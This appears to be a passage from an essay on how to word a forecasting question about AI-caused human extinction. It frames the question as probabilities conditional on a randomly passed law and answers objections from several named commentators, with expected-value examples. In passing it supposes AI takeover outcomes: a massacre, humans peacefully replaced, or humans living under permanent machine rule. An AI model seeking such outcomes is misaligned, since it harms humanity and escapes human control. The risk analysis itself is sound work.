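The random draw makes the policy an intervention, so the two answers are P(E | A and do(law)) and P(E | A and do(no law)). Without the draw, respondents might take the law as a sign that the government is careful in other ways. The outcome includes every cause of extinction because judges might disagree about whether AI had caused, say, a nuclear war. Causes unrelated to AI should add about the same amount to both answers, so they mostly cancel in the difference.

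This removes Korb's objections to the missing time frame and the word "provably". It also removes Demski's worry that the condition was already true, because nobody has reported an AI that meets the new condition. The new condition doesn't mention proof, so even Loosemore, who rejected Kruel's premises, might be able to answer. Nielsen and Yudkowsky wanted estimates to depend on people's choices, and the new question is about one such choice.

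Suppose someone thinks the probability of extinction would be 6% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't, and counts extinction as a loss of 100 units. They should support the law if its drawbacks amount to less than 2 units. Someone with an imprecise credence should give pairs of probabilities, such as 6% with 8% and 1.5% with 2%, because two separate ranges wouldn't show how much difference they think the law makes.

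The definitions still have some problems. The panel would have to decide, for example, whether an AI that hired an engineer to repair a cooling system had worked "without human help". The law would need a full text before anyone could judge its effect. The outcome still includes both a massacre and the peaceful replacement that Shiller recommends, and it leaves out a future in which humans live comfortably under permanent machine rule.

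The new wording also can't supply the missing evidence, so two respondents who understand (b) the same way might still answer 0.01% and 95%. If both expected the law to cut the risk by a quarter at a loss of 1 unit, the first should oppose it and the second should support it.
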